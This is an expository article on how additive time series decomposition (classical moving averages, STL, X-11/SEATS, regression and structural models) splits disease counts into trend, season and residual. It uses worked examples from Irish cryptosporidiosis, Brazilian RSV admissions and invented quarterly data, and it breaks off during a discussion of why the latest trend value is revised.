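# Additive time series decomposition and its limits for epidemiological forecasting

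## What does it mean to split a disease series into trend, season and residual?

Time series decomposition is a family of statistical methods that split measurements taken at regular intervals into a few simpler series. In the additive form, these simpler series sum to the original. Statistical agencies use decomposition to remove the yearly pattern from employment and sales figures. Epidemiologists use it to split disease counts, usually into three parts: a slowly changing trend, a seasonal component that repeats every year, and a residual that contains everything else.

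Cryptosporidiosis, a diarrhoeal illness caused by a parasite that people catch from water, food, animals or other people, is seasonal in Ireland. In *Spatiotemporal epidemiology of cryptosporidiosis in the Republic of Ireland, 2008–2017*, Boudou, Cleary and colleagues (2021) analysed 4,509 cases from those ten years. The ten Aprils had 916 cases in total and the ten Januaries had 136, an average of about 92 per April and 14 per January, compared with about 38 across all months. A rise from 14 to 92 is therefore normal for an Irish spring, though it would look alarming to someone who saw only one year of the data.

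### The additive identity

Additive decomposition writes the count in month t as

y(t) = T(t) + S(t) + R(t)

where y(t) is the data, T(t) the trend, S(t) the seasonal component and R(t) the residual. All four are in the same units, here cases per month. The trend is the level of the series once the seasonal ups and downs have averaged out. The seasonal component is the amount by which a given month usually sits above or below that level, and the residual is whatever remains after subtracting the other two. It can be negative.

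The seasonal component, S(t), needs a period, m, the number of observations in one full cycle. Dokumentov and Hyndman (2020), in *STR*, give the two most common cases as m = 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern and m = 7 for daily data with a weekly one. If the pattern never changes, S(t) = S(t − m), so twelve numbers describe the whole seasonal component of a monthly series.

The twelve seasonal values in a year must sum to zero. Otherwise, one could add 10 cases to every seasonal value, subtract 10 from the trend, and get the same total. With this rule, the trend represents the level of the series and the seasonal values represent departures from it. The residual has to vary around zero for the same reason, as MathWorks' *Time Series Decomposition* notes.

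A crude decomposition for Ireland assumes a flat trend of 38 cases a month, which gives seasonal values of about +54 for April and −24 for January. Boudou and colleagues used a more flexible method called STL, which estimates the parts by repeated local smoothing. They applied it to sporadic cases, meaning those with no link to travel or to a recognised outbreak, and found a residual of +56 for April 2016. Because every term is measured in cases, this means that April had 56 more cases than the trend and the usual spring excess combined. They also decomposed rural and urban cases separately and found residuals of +38 and +18 for the same month, which add up to 56.

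The idea that a series is a sum of hidden components came from astronomy and meteorology and became popular in English economics between 1825 and 1875, according to *Issues Involved with the Seasonal Adjustment of Economic Time Series* (Bell and Hillmer, 1984). A method that Persons published in 1919 for business statistics prompted a surge of work on decomposition. Sydenstricker and Britten of the US Public Health Service, who were investigating influenza, were apparently the first to adjust data with a seasonal pattern that varied from year to year.

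### One observed number, three unobserved ones

Ten years of monthly data give 120 equations and 360 unknowns. Requiring the season to repeat exactly each year reduces its 120 values to 11 free ones (the twelfth follows from the sum-to-zero rule), but any trend still satisfies the identity, because the residual R(t) is whatever remains after subtracting the trend and season. The trend could pass through every data point, with no season or residual, or it could be a horizontal line.

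To get a useful answer, the analyst has to assume something about how smooth the trend is and how stable the season is. Dokumentov and Hyndman write their assumptions down, which makes them easy to inspect. They measure the roughness of the trend by its second difference, T(t) − 2T(t − 1) + T(t − 2), which is zero whenever three consecutive values lie on a straight line. In outline, the simplest version of their method then picks the trend and season that minimise

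One way to split a disease series is to choose the trend, seasonal pattern and residual that add up to the series and minimize (sum of squared residuals) + a × (squared second differences of the trend) + b × (squared second differences of the seasonal pattern over time).

The weight a controls how much the trend can bend. When a is very large, the trend becomes a straight line, and every bend in the data goes into the season or the residual. As a shrinks towards zero, the trend follows every bump and the residual disappears. The weight b likewise controls how much the seasonal pattern can change. Dokumentov and Hyndman choose both weights by cross-validation, that is, by hiding some observations and checking how well the fit to the others predicts them.

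More data does not settle how to split a series. *An ARIMA-Model-Based Approach to Seasonal Adjustment* (Hillmer and Tiao, 1982) shows that even when the analyst already knows the statistical model that the observed series follows, a series that can be split at all has infinitely many acceptable splits, except in one borderline case. These splits differ in how much pure noise is in the trend and season and how much is in the residual. Hillmer and Tiao chose to put as much noise as possible in the residual, which gives the steadiest trend and season. They had reasons for preferring this split, but said plainly that the choice was arbitrary.

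Bell and Hillmer then illustrated the point with an artificial series of 900 values, which they built in two ways. The first combined a very steady season with a noisy non-seasonal part. In the second, the random shocks to the season had about forty times the variance, and the non-seasonal part was less noisy. Both versions added up to exactly the same series. Bell and Hillmer's estimates of the season had errors of the expected size when they assumed the version they had actually used, and considerably larger errors when they assumed the other. Someone who had only the summed series could not have known which assumption to make, so they concluded that "there is not enough information in the data to define the components."

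Hafen, Anderson and colleagues (2009), in *Syndromic surveillance*, decomposed the square roots of daily counts of respiratory complaints at emergency departments in Indiana. They did not average the same date across years, because influenza peaks at different times in different winters, and in some winters it peaks twice. Their seasonal component therefore follows the actual shape of each winter, and a bad influenza year appears as a higher seasonal peak. If they had required the same pattern every year, much of that excess would have ended up in the residual. Both decompositions are legitimate, but a small winter residual means something different in each, so a residual is hard to interpret without knowing the settings that produced it.

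### Seasons and cycles

A season has a fixed, known period, because the calendar drives it. A cycle also rises and falls, but its period varies. A cycle usually lasts at least two years, according to the University of New Mexico course notes *Ch3. Time series decomposition*.

Many infections have both a yearly season and a longer cycle. *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes a common and mostly mild pneumonia, returns in large outbreaks every three to seven years, and no single seasonal period m fits its history in Denmark. Nielsen, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Complex multiannual cycles of Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, looked for its period in Danish test results. The strongest multi-year period was about 4.1 years from 1958 to 1995, although annual outbreaks partly took over in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Between 2010 and 2020 the period was about 5 years, and then the COVID-19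 restrictions largely broke the pattern.

When the analyst sets m = 12, the seasonal component has only one value for each calendar month, so it can't represent a cycle longer than a year. Suppose a hypothetical disease has a two-year cycle, with 300 cases in March of an epidemic year and 40 in March of a quiet one. Suppose also that the trend follows the yearly level and is 100 in the first March and 20 in the second. Subtracting the trend leaves 200 and 20. The seasonal value for March is their average, 110, and the residuals are +90 and −90. The trend has absorbed part of the cycle, and the rest remains in the residual, where it changes sign every year.

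Whether a longer cycle of four or five years ends up in the trend or the residual depends mostly on how flexible the trend is. The textbook page OTexts' *6.1 Time series components* calls the first component the "trend-cycle", and a smoother that averages over a year or so will follow a five-year swing. MathWorks describes a stiffer trend, a straight line or a polynomial, and expects cycles of unpredictable length to appear in the residual. If the trend is flexible, a two- or three-year fall in the trend for *Mycoplasma* cases may only be the decline after the last outbreak's peak, rather than a lasting decrease.

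An analyst who is sure of a two-year cycle can set m = 24 and move the cycle into the seasonal component. This works as long as the cycle lasts. Measles is the classic example of a disease with a two-year cycle, but *Long-term dynamics of measles in London* describes historical records from several places in which the frequency and size of epidemics changed over decades.

### What people do with the parts

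The simplest use of decomposition is to describe a series. Boudou and colleagues used it to show that Irish outbreak cases have a second, smaller peak in September, and that travel-related cases peak in August and September instead of April. Hafen and colleagues found a weekly pattern in the Indiana counts, which were highest on Sunday or Monday and lowest on Thursday or Friday. They attributed the slow rise at some hospitals to a growing number of patients.

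Seasonal adjustment subtracts S(t), leaving T(t) + R(t), so readers can compare April with January directly. Because the residual remains, the adjusted series is not smooth, and OTexts warns that its upturns and downturns can mislead anyone looking for a turning point. Bell and Hillmer preferred to model the original data with the season included. They thought adjustment was justifiable mainly as a simplification for readers without statistical training, provided that it loses little information, and they considered it an open question whether this condition holds.

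Surveillance teams look for unusual counts, so they treat the trend and season as background. Hafen and colleagues computed an expected count for each day from the systematic parts of the series, and raised an alarm when a count as high as the observed one would rarely occur by chance. To test the method, they added artificial outbreaks, with a time course like that of anthrax, to real counts from three emergency departments. They compared it with three moving-average rules and a regression model, setting every method to give false alarms on 3% of days. The decomposition method detected the largest share of outbreaks in all nine scenarios.

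Forecasting is the remaining use of decomposition, and the most demanding, because it requires the parts to continue into future months. OTexts' *6.8 Forecasting with decomposition* describes decomposition as primarily a way to study a series and its past changes, though it can also be used for prediction.

### How infections produce the counts

The additive identity applies equally well to other series, such as beer sales. But infectious disease counts come from a particular process, which a few terms from epidemiology can describe.

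Incidence is the number or rate of new cases in a period. Ireland's cryptosporidiosis incidence in 2017 was 12.0 per 100,000 residents, compared with a European Union mean of 3.2. These figures count only reported cases, and a case is reported only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor orders a test, the test detects the infection and someone files the result. The usual simplification is that reported cases equal true infections times a reporting fraction. For *Mycoplasma* that fraction is probably low, since many infections cause no symptoms, and an older Danish blood test had a sensitivity of only 20 to 80%. If a better test raises the fraction, the estimated trend also rises, even when no more people are ill.

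Susceptibles are the people who can still catch the infection because they lack immunity. The transmission rate measures how readily infection passes to them from infected people, and it can change with weather and with contact patterns such as school terms. The basic equation connects these quantities:

new cases = transmission rate × current cases × susceptible share

Each time step is roughly as long as a person stays infectious, about two weeks for measles. *tsiR* (Becker and Grenfell, 2017) describes software that fits a variant of this equation to case reports. The variant uses the number of susceptibles instead of the share, which only changes the units of the transmission rate. It also raises current cases to a power, which measles researchers commonly set at 0.97; a power of 1 gives the simple form above. A second equation tracks the number of susceptibles. For an infection that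 gives lifelong immunity, *Bias in the estimated reporting fraction due to vaccination* writes this number as the previous number, plus births, minus new infections.

Suppose the transmission rate is 15 and 8% of people are susceptible. Each case then produces 15 × 0.08 = 1.2 new ones, so 100 cases become 120 and then, if the susceptible share has barely changed, 144. The epidemic grows until infections reduce that share to 1/15, or about 6.7%, and then shrinks. Births slowly add new susceptibles. *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States* presents this depletion and renewal, together with the effect of school holidays on transmission, as the standard explanation of recurrent measles epidemics.

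None of these quantities appears in y(t) = T(t) + S(t) + R(t). The identity adds its terms, but the epidemic equation multiplies the transmission rate by the number of current cases, so a 10% rise in the rate produces 12 extra cases when there are 100 current ones and 120 when there are 1,000. This is one argument for multiplicative decomposition. The epidemic equation also makes each period's cases depend on the previous period's, which the identity does not. If an unusually wet April infects more people, they go on to infect others in May, when the weather may be normal. A cause that lasted one month can then leave a run of positive residuals over several.

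## How does the classical method calculate the three parts?

The classical method splits a series by assuming that a one-year moving average gives the trend and that the seasonal component is identical every year. It dates from the 1920s and needs only simple arithmetic. In *Appendices to "The Smoothing of Time Series"*, Macaulay (1931) recalled suggesting it when a government bureau asked him for a simple way to find seasonal fluctuations in economic data. He thought it rough but reported that it had been widely used, usually with good results. The Census Bureau's *Selected Papers from "Applied Time Series Analysis of Economic Data"* traces X-11, the bureau's seasonal adjustment method, to a version Macaulay developed that divides by the moving average instead of subtracting it.

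### The calculation

For a series with m observations per year, the additive version has four steps.

1. Estimate the trend at each period by averaging the counts over one year centred on that period.
2. Subtract this trend from the data.
3. Average the differences separately for each position in the calendar, so that all the Januaries give one number, all the Februaries another, and so on. Then subtract the mean of these m numbers from each of them, so that they sum to zero. The results are the seasonal values, and they repeat unchanged every year.
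4. Subtract the trend and the seasonal values from the data to get the residual.

The first step needs some care when m is even. Four quarters have no middle quarter, so their average belongs to a point halfway between the second and the third. The usual solution is to average two neighbouring four-quarter averages, one centred half a quarter too early and the other half a quarter too late. The textbook page *Moving averages* calls the result a 2×4 moving average, and in general a 2×m one. For quarterly data it works out as

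T(t) = [½y(t − 2) + y(t − 1) + y(t) + y(t + 1) + ½y(t + 2)] / 4

For quarterly data, the moving average covers five quarters, with a weight of 1/4 on each of the middle three and 1/8 on each of the two at the ends. For monthly data, it covers 13 months, with a weight of 1/12 on each of the middle eleven and 1/24 on each of the two at the ends. When the seasonal period m is odd, as in daily data with a weekly pattern, an ordinary average of m values is already centred.

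Subtracting the trend before averaging by calendar position keeps growth from being mistaken for a seasonal pattern. In a growing series, each December comes eleven months after the January of the same year, so growth alone makes the December average higher. Macaulay noted that, with many years of data, one can also average the raw values for each month and then correct for a straight-line trend. He also compared two ways to estimate the trend in 97 months of interest rates, a one-year moving average and an elaborate 43-term smoother, and found that they gave practically identical seasonal values. For similar data, he expected the choice of smoother to matter only when the series covered fewer than eight or nine years.

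### Why a one-year average removes the season

The first and last quarters in the formula are the same quarter of the year in consecutive years, so their half weights add up to one full weight and every quarter of the year counts equally. The seasonal values sum to zero by definition, so they add nothing to the average. The result is the average of the trend plus the average of the residuals, and the residuals tend to cancel each other.

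The seasonal values cancel out of a moving average only if its window covers a whole number of years. If the quarterly seasonal values are +30, −10, −40 and +20, a three-quarter average centred on the third quarter includes (−10 − 40 + 20)/3 = −10, so it puts the trend 10 cases too low. The seasonal pattern must also be the same each year. If this winter's peak is higher than last winter's, the seasonal values in the window no longer sum to zero, and part of the difference enters the trend.

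### Twelve quarters with one outbreak

The true parts of the following series are known because it is invented. It gives twelve quarterly counts of a winter disease: 132, 94, 66, 128, 140, 102, 98, 136, 148, 110, 82 and 144. The trend is 100 + 2t, where t is the quarter number, and the seasonal values are +30 in winter, −10 in spring, −40 in summer and +20 in autumn. A single outbreak adds 24 cases in quarter 7, and there is no random noise.

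For quarter 7, the estimated trend is (70 + 102 + 98 + 136 + 74)/4 = 120, where 70 and 74 are half the counts in quarters 5 and 9. The true trend is 114. The same calculation for the other quarters gives this table.

| Quarter | Season | Count | True trend | Estimated trend | Count minus estimated trend | Estimated seasonal value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Winter | 132 | 102 | – | – | +27 | – |
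| 2 | Spring | 94 | 104 | – | – | −13 | – |
| 3 | Summer | 66 | 106 | 106 | −40 | −31 | −9 |
| 4 | Autumn | 128 | 108 | 108 | +20 | +17 | +3 |
| 5 | Winter | 140 | 110 | 113 | +27 | +27 | 0 |
| 6 | Spring | 102 | 112 | 118 | −16 | −13 | −3 |
| 7 | Summer | 98 | 114 | 120 | −22 | −31 | +9 |
| 8 | Autumn | 136 | 116 | 122 | +14 | +17 | −3 |
| 9 | Winter | 148 | 118 | 121 | +27 | +27 | 0 |
| 10 | Spring | 110 | 120 | 120 | −10 | −13 | +3 |
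| 11 | Summer | 82 | 122 | – | – | −31 | – |
| 12 | Autumn | 144 | 124 | – | – | +17 | – |

The summer value, −31, is the average of −40 and −22. The four seasonal averages are +27, −13, −31 and +17. They sum to zero, so the adjustment in step 3 changes nothing. If they had been +28, −12, −30 and +18, which sum to 4, the adjustment would have subtracted 1 from each.

Without the outbreak, the method would have recovered the true parts exactly at every point where it gives a trend, because a centred average reproduces a straight line. Every error in the table therefore comes from the outbreak's 24 extra cases.

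### Where the 24 cases went

Macaulay (1931), in *Graduating by Simple Moving Averages and by the Mid-Ordinates of Third-Degree Parabolas*, described smoothing as spreading each observation over its neighbours in proportion to the weights. The outbreak's 24 extra cases in quarter 7 add 3, 6, 6, 6 and 3 cases to the estimated trend in quarters 5 to 9. Since 6 of them go into the trend in quarter 7, 18 are left in that quarter. The method then averages those 18 with the zero excess in quarter 3, an ordinary summer. This adds 9 to the summer seasonal value, raising it from −40 to −31, and leaves only 9 in the residual.

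Quarter 3 was a normal summer, but the seasonal value for summer is now 9 cases too high, so quarter 3 gets a residual of −9. Someone looking only at the residuals could not tell whether quarter 7 was unusually high or quarter 3 unusually low. A forecast that reused the seasonal values would also add the 9 extra cases to future summers.

The estimated trend is also misleading. It rises by 10 between quarters 4 and 6, while the true trend rises by 4, and most of that apparent acceleration comes before the outbreak. It then falls from 122 to 120 between quarters 8 and 10, as the outbreak leaves the window, while the true trend rises from 116 to 120.

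Dagum argues in *Time Series Modeling and Decomposition* (2010) that unusual values are much easier to find in the residual than in the raw data, where seasonal variation hides them. In this example, the raw count of 98 in quarter 7 is lower than the counts on either side, so it would not attract attention. Dagum also says that residuals quantify the effect of known events, but here the residual understates the outbreak by more than half.

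Longer series do better. If an outbreak lasts one period and is well away from the ends, and if n years contribute to each seasonal value, the share that reaches the residual is

(1 − 1/m) × (1 − 1/n)

With m = 4 and n = 2, this is 3/8, or 9 of the 24 cases. Ten years of monthly data give m = 12 and n = 9, because the method can't calculate a trend for the first and last six months. The share is then about 81%, or between 19 and 20 of the 24 cases. The trend absorbs more of a longer outbreak. If 24 extra cases occur in each of six consecutive months, the trend in the middle of the outbreak is 12 cases too high.

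The Python library statsmodels accepts as little as two full years of data. Two years of quarterly counts give only four trend values, one for each quarter of the year. Each seasonal value then comes from a single difference, and the residual is the same constant in all four quarters, so an outbreak would not show up in it.

### No trend at either end

Quarters 1, 2, 11 and 12 have no estimated trend or residual because the average needs two quarters on each side. With monthly data the gap is six months at each end, and for disease surveillance the last six months usually matter most.

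Software can fill the gap only by adding an assumption. An option in statsmodels, off by default, extends the trend along a straight line fitted to nearby trend values. In the invented series, the outbreak had distorted those values. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis and forecasting of syphilis trends in mainland China*, instead repeated the first and last available trend values six times each. Their monthly data ran from January 2004 to November 2023, so this method made their trend flat from May 2023 onwards. The highest count they reported, 61,068 cases, was in November 2023, the last month of the flat stretch, so the trend could not show whether it was part of a new rise.

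### Rapid changes come out too smooth

Suppose quarterly cases of a disease with no seasonal pattern jump from 100 to 200 and stay there. The 2×4 average gives 112.5 and 137.5 in the last two quarters before the jump, and 162.5 and 187.5 in the first two after it. The estimated trend starts rising half a year before the jump and keeps rising after it. The method assigns the differences between this trend and the actual cases to the seasonal part and the residual. The textbook page *Classical decomposition* shows the same problem in European orders for electrical equipment. Orders dropped steeply in 2009, but the estimated trend fell too gradually, leaving a run of large negative residuals.

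The trend also flattens epidemic cycles. Macaulay warned that a one-year average does not reach the peaks and troughs of a cycle unless the cycle lasts at least 72 months. With the monthly weights applied to a smooth wave, the trend keeps about 95% of the height of a six-year wave, 90% of a four-year wave and 63% of a two-year wave. The trend would therefore leave out over a third of the height of a two-year measles cycle. Real epidemics have sharper peaks than a smooth wave, so they lose more height.

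A recent study of hospital admissions shows how a large, abrupt change affects the estimates. In *Trends and estimated costs of hospitalizations potentially associated with respiratory syncytial virus*, de Carvalho, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied Brazilian children under five admitted with bronchitis or bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. They applied `decompose`, the standard function for the classical method in the statistical language R, to monthly data from 2014 to 2024. They left out the first three months of 2025 to avoid distorting the seasonal pattern. Meyer likewise writes in the function's documentation, *Classical Seasonal Decomposition by Moving Averages*, that it works well only with whole years.

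They report that admissions rose from 3,548 in July 2014 to 8,110 in June 2023. These look like trend values, not monthly counts, because the trend for a series that starts in January begins in July, and 3,548 is almost exactly a twelfth of the 42,593 admissions in 2014.

Annual admissions fell from 58,145 in 2019 to 15,358 in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The average for October 2019 includes April 2020, so the drop started lowering the trend about six months before it happened. By April 2020 the trend already reflected part of the drop, so that month's residual of −3,293 understates how far admissions fell below their earlier level.

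That April also affected the residuals of the other Aprils. The residuals for one calendar month sum to roughly zero over the years, for the same reason that quarters 3 and 7 have residuals of −9 and +9. The Brazilian series has residuals for ten Aprils, so if one is −3,293, the other nine must average about +366, even if nothing unusual happened in those months.

### One season for all years

De Carvalho and colleagues also report that seasonality "remained stable". Their decomposition could not have shown a change, because the method repeats the same twelve values every year. They also found a correlation of 0.60 between admissions in one month and admissions twelve months earlier, and their plots of the raw counts by month show a peak between March and July. These results establish that a yearly cycle exists, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it kept the same size and timing.

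If the seasonal pattern changes over time, the changes go mainly into the residual. De Carvalho and colleagues found that the residuals varied more after the pandemic and suggested that better detection and reporting may explain it. Using fixed seasonal values could produce the same result. Admissions more than doubled over the period, and if the autumn peak in Brazil grew with them, a single set of seasonal values would understate the peak in later years. The residual of +1,742 in June 2023 could then be partly an ordinary seasonal peak in a year with many admissions. A decomposition that allows the seasonal pattern to change would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

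Macaulay had already met this problem in the interest rates. Their seasonal fluctuations were much smaller after 1915, following the creation of the Federal Reserve. He called it "quite illegitimate" to remove the old pattern from the new data. For sudden changes, he proposed using one set of seasonal values before the change and another after it. For gradual changes, he calculated a moving season from nine neighbouring years at a time.

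### Limiting the damage from unusual values

Macaulay's moving season reduced the effect of outliers. For each January, he took nine consecutive January differences from the trend, dropped the largest and smallest, and averaged the other seven. This would usually remove the value from a single outbreak, so the outbreak would not raise the seasonal value much. It would still distort the trend, which is calculated before any values are dropped. The invented series has only two differences per season, so dropping the largest and smallest would leave none.

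Surveillance teams have the same problem when past outbreaks inflate the number of cases they expect. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes the UK Health Security Agency's system, which fits a trend and a yearly pattern to the previous five years of weekly counts. The system then reduces the influence of past weeks that fit badly. If a week's standardised residual is above 2.58, the system divides that week's weight by the square of the residual, so a residual of 4 reduces the weight to a sixteenth of its usual value. Later decomposition methods use robust smoothing for a similar purpose.

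Such corrections work only if the first fit leaves the outbreak with an unusually large residual. In the invented series, quarters 3 and 7 have residuals of equal size, so a rule that gave less weight to large residuals, positive or negative, would treat the normal summer and the outbreak alike.

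## How do later methods estimate the parts, and why is the latest trend uncertain?

STL, the method that Boudou and colleagues applied to Irish cryptosporidiosis, lets the seasonal pattern change over the years and gives a trend value for every month, including the last. Cleveland, Cleveland, McRae and Terpenning published it in 1990. In place of the classical method's plain averages it uses loess, a smoother that fits a constant or a straight line to nearby points. To smooth the value for one month, loess takes a window of neighbouring points and weights each of them by

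(1 − (d/h)³)³

where d is the point's distance from that month and h is the distance to the farthest point in the window. The month itself has a weight of 1, a point halfway to the edge has 0.67, and the farthest point has 0. The height of the fitted line at that month is the smoothed value.

### The steps of STL

STL starts with a trend of zero and repeats six steps. *STL\InnerStl.cs*, a file of program code for Microsoft's .NET, runs them in this order:

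1. Subtract the current trend from the data.
2. Smooth each calendar position across the years: all the Januaries with loess, then all the Februaries, and so on.
3. Find any slow movement left in the result, using moving averages and loess.
4. Subtract that slow movement. What remains is the seasonal component.
5. Subtract the seasonal component from the data.
6. Smooth this seasonally adjusted series with loess to get a new trend.

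*Correlation recurrent units* (2022) explains that step 3 applies three moving averages in a row, two each covering a full seasonal period and one covering three points. The Irish data show why this step is needed. On the first pass the trend is still zero, so the smoothed April values are near 92 cases and the smoothed January values near 14. The moving averages give about 38, the mean of all months, and subtracting it leaves a seasonal component that varies around zero. The 38 cases then become part of the trend in step 6. On later passes, there is much less to subtract.

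R's standard STL function makes two passes by default, and very few are needed, according to R Documentation's *Seasonal Decomposition of Time Series by Loess*.

### How the two windows divide up an epidemic

The user of STL chooses how many years the seasonal smoother covers and how many months the trend smoother covers. These two windows have the most influence on whether an epidemic appears in the seasonal component, the trend or the remainder. *Time Series Methods and Ensemble Models to Nowcast Dengue* (2020), which applied STL to weekly dengue counts with a period of 52, lists six settings in all.

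The seasonal window should be an odd number of years, at least 7. With a window of 7 in the middle of a long series, each April's seasonal value gets about 29% of its weight from that same April, 26% from each neighbouring April and 10% from each April two years away. An outbreak with 100 extra cases in one April raises that year's seasonal value by about 29 in step 2 and the next year's by 26, and has no effect three years later. With the "periodic" setting, which replaces the smoothing with a plain mean, the same outbreak in a ten-year series would add 10 cases to every April's seasonal value.

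R has no default for this window, so the analyst must choose one. Statsmodels' *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS (STL)* gives the Python default as 7 years, which lets the seasonal pattern change a good deal over time.

The trend window matters more for long epidemics. Suppose an epidemic adds 100 cases a month for seven months and the seasonal values are already correct. In the middle month, if it is far from the ends of the series, the loess weights split the 100 added cases as follows.

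| Trend window | Extra cases in the trend | Extra cases in the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 88 | 12 |
| 19 months (R's default with a fixed season) | 64 | 36 |
| 61 months | 20 | 80 |

This epidemic would be hard to see in the residual with the 13-month window, but that window might be preferable if the trend is meant to follow the current level of disease.

*Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data* (2026), which uses 46 quarters of economic indicators from India, deliberately sets a short trend window of seven quarters so that the trend can bend with the COVID-19 shock. A window of 13 quarters or more would have left the drop in the residual as noise. The paper describes windows of that length as the standard default, but R's formula gives 7 or 9 for quarterly data, so the paper's choice is less unusual than that description implies.

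### Giving less weight to unusual months

STL has an optional outer loop that limits the damage from outliers. After a decomposition, it compares each residual with six times the median absolute residual. A month beyond that limit gets a weight of zero in the next round of smoothing. Within the limit, the weight is

(1 − (residual / limit)²)²

If the median absolute residual is 5 cases, the limit is 30, and a month with a residual of 15 keeps 56% of its normal weight. The loess fits then run again with the new weights. With this option on, R runs 15 rounds by default. The outlier stays in the data, but most of it now appears in the residual because it no longer pulls the trend and seasonal estimates towards it.

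R Documentation includes an example with monthly deaths from lung disease among British men in the 1970s. The robust version in effect ignores ten of the 72 months when it estimates the trend and season, which is a concern because outliers in disease series are often epidemics.

The outer loop can miss an outbreak that the first fit already follows closely, as can happen when an epidemic is long and the trend window is short. The UK Health Security Agency's reweighting has the same limitation.

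### X-11 and X-13ARIMA-SEATS

Statistical agencies mostly use a different family of methods, which includes X-11. Much like STL, X-11 alternates between estimating the trend and the season, but it uses fixed sets of moving-average weights instead of loess. It takes a one-year moving average as a first trend, averages each calendar month over several neighbouring years to estimate the season, removes that season, and smooths again with a better trend filter. It also reduces the weight of extreme values.

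Near the end of a series, X-11 lacks the future data that its symmetric averages need. Later versions first fit an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. They extend the series with the model's forecasts and then apply the averages. X-13ARIMA-SEATS, the Census Bureau's current program, also does this and can estimate calendar effects, such as the number of working days in a month.

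The program offers SEATS, a method from the Bank of Spain, as an alternative to the X-11 averages. McElroy (2006) describes how it works in *The Error in Business Cycle Estimates Obtained from Seasonally Adjusted Data*. SEATS fits one ARIMA model to the observed series and derives from it a separate model for each part, following Hillmer and Tiao's rule of putting as much noise as possible in the residual. It then estimates each part as a weighted sum of the observations, with weights derived from the models. The derivation sometimes fails because no valid set of component models exists for the fitted ARIMA model.

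### Regression with a line and a wave

Epidemiologists have often used something simpler, an ordinary regression:

y(t) = a + bt + c sin(2πt/m) + d cos(2πt/m) + R(t)

The trend is the straight line a + bt. The sine and cosine terms add up to a smooth wave that rises √(c² + d²) above the trend and falls the same amount below it, and the relative size of c and d determines when it peaks. If c = 30 and d = 40, the wave rises 50 cases above the trend. Describing the season this way takes two numbers instead of the eleven that a free monthly pattern needs, but the wave can only have one peak and one trough, half a year apart. A second pair of terms with half the period allows a sharper peak or a second peak.

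Robert Serfling, of what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used this regression in 1963 to estimate how many deaths influenza epidemics caused. Many influenza deaths are recorded under other causes, so Serfling estimated how many pneumonia and influenza deaths to expect without an epidemic and treated the rest as excess. The data came in four-week periods, so m was 13. Serfling defined an epidemic as two periods in a row with deaths more than 1.64 standard deviations above the baseline. If the residuals are normal and independent, deaths in a given period would exceed that threshold by chance about one time in 20, and deaths in two given consecutive periods would both exceed it about one time in 400.

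This method differs from those above in the data it is fitted to. Serfling left out epidemic periods, so they could not raise the baseline. In the version Dushoff (2006) describes, the analyst fits the wave only to summer deaths. Simonsen and colleagues used such a baseline to estimate about 21,000 influenza deaths a year in the United States between 1972 and 1992.

This avoids the contamination that distorts the classical seasonal values, but the winter baseline is now an extrapolation from summer. If deaths from cold weather or other respiratory viruses rise more steeply in winter than the wave does, the method counts the difference as influenza, and no one can detect the error from the summer data.

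### The structural model

A structural time series model writes down how each part changes from one month to the next. A common version keeps the additive identity and adds three equations:

T(t) = T(t − 1) + B(t − 1) + u(t)

B(t) = B(t − 1) + v(t)

S(t) = −[S(t − 1) + S(t − 2) + … + S(t − m + 1)] + w(t)

T(t) is the level of the trend and B(t) is its slope, the number of cases it gains per month. The terms u, v and w are random shocks with a mean of zero. The level rises by the slope plus a shock, and the slope drifts. In the last equation, any m consecutive seasonal values sum to a shock instead of zero, so the seasonal pattern can change gradually.

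The sizes of the shocks control how quickly the trend and season can change, as the windows do in STL. If u, v and w are all zero, the model is a straight line plus a fixed season. If v is large, the trend bends easily. The analyst usually estimates the variances of the shocks from the data by maximum likelihood, then uses an algorithm called the Kalman smoother to compute the most likely level, slope and season for every month.

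This model is closely related to Dokumentov and Hyndman's penalty method. When u is zero, the second difference of the trend is the shock v, and Cho and Matteson (2026) show in *BASTION* that penalising squared second differences is equivalent to assuming normally distributed shocks. The penalty weight equals the variance of the residual divided by the variance of v. Fitting a stiff trend therefore means assuming that the slope changes little compared with the noise in the counts.

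Cho and Matteson also prove that, for fixed penalty weights, this trend and the sum-to-zero rule for the seasonal part give exactly one decomposition when there is a single seasonal period. If the penalty only discourages changes from one year to the next, a constant can still move between trend and season, and the sum-to-zero rule prevents this. With two seasonal periods, such as a week and a year, the decomposition is not unique unless the analyst adds another constraint.

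The BASTION method keeps the trend smooth most of the time but lets it jump when the data support a jump. It also has a separate term for outliers and lets the noise level vary over time. These features are attractive for disease counts, though the real series used to evaluate the method include airline passengers and electricity demand.

Structural models need many years of data to separate a multi-year cycle from the trend. McElroy found it hard to get good estimates without about 30 years of monthly observations, and few surveillance systems have collected comparable counts for that long.

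### Which methods give a margin of error

STL and the classical method give a single estimate of each part, with no uncertainty interval. X-11 has no built-in error formula either, because it does not start from a statistical model. Cho and Matteson list two extensions of STL that also lack intervals: MSTL, which handles several seasonal periods, and RobustSTL, which handles outliers and abrupt changes.

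Methods built on an explicit model provide uncertainty intervals. Regression gives standard errors for its coefficients, which can be used to calculate standard errors for the trend and season. These errors are too small if the residuals are autocorrelated, as they usually are in an epidemic. SEATS, structural models, BASTION and STR (Dokumentov and Hyndman) give an expected error for each part in each month.

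All these intervals assume the model is right. An analyst could calculate a narrow interval around the wrong split of Bell and Hillmer's artificial series.

### Why the newest trend value keeps changing

In the middle of a series, a smoother uses observations from both sides. At the end, it has only past observations, so the latest ones carry more weight. With R's 19-month trend window, a month in the middle of the series contributes about 10% of its own trend value, while the last month contributes about 28%. Nine months later, that same month has a full set of neighbours, its weight falls to about 10%, and its trend value changes even if no counts have been corrected.

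Statistics Canada publishes the weights it uses to estimate trends in monthly series without a seasonal pattern, including seasonally adjusted ones, so the revisions are easy to calculate. A month with complete data on both sides gets a weight of 0.224, and the rest is divided among the six months on each side. For the newest month, the agency drops the weights for the six future months and rescales the others to sum to 1. This raises the newest month's weight to 0.224/0.612, or 0.366.

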